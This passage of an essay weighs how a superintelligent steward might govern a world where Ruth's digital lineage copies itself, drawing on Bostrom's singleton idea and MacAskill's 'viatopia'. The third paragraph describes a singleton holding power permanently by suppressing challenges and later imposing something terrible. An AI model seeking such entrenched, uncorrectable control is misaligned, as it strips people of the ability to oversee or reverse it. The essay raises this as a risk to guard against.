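How long a measure lasts may matter more than how restrictive it is. If the steward pauses all copying for a year and this turns out to be a mistake, Ruth's lineage reaches every later size a year late. If it allows a year of copying and that turns out to be the mistake, the lineage is 4,096 times as large, and the steward has no ethical way to shrink it. So when the steward is unsure, a pause is usually the easier error to correct. Ruth still loses a year of something she values, though, and the particular people she would have created may never exist. The pause also stops being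 temporary if the steward can renew it whenever it likes.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a possible world authority in which a superintelligent machine enforces only a few background conditions, while the inhabitants or their elected representatives decide its goals. One such condition could be that no lineage may take more than its share of unclaimed sites. Most people would never be restricted by this rule, and they could repeal it if it turned out to be a mistake.

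But the power used to enforce a mild rule may not be mild or reversible. Bostrom warns that a singleton might be able to stay in control forever by preventing any challenge from within. It could govern lightly for a thousand years and then impose something terrible, and nobody could stop it. The steward therefore needs far stronger grounds for holding such power permanently than for making any single rule.

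MacAskill thinks people don't yet know enough about the best possible future to aim straight for it, and that fixing today's best guess forever would preserve mistakes nobody can see yet. He would aim for a society that can steer itself towards something better, which he calls "viatopia". His argument counts equally against a permanent law that everyone must keep long dinners and against letting Ruth's lineage take every site by month 30. The lineage's expansion would be just as hard to undo as the law, and nobody would have chosen it after careful thought.

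He also opposes giving all power to one actor. If countries are going to build superintelligence together, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single democracy, because any one of them might become authoritarian. If each of five countries independently had a one in five chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about one in 3,000. Ruth's world could use the same idea by letting the copying limit lapse every few years unless five separate councils agreed to renew it. Ruth could then end the limit by persuading just one council not to renew it.

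The mildest way to protect leisure requires almost no authority. People who enjoy leisure could store copies of themselves and buy a few thousand sites while these were cheap, and the steward would only have to guard their property as it guards Ruth's. If Ruth's descendants wanted to know what they had given up, they could run the copies and ask them.
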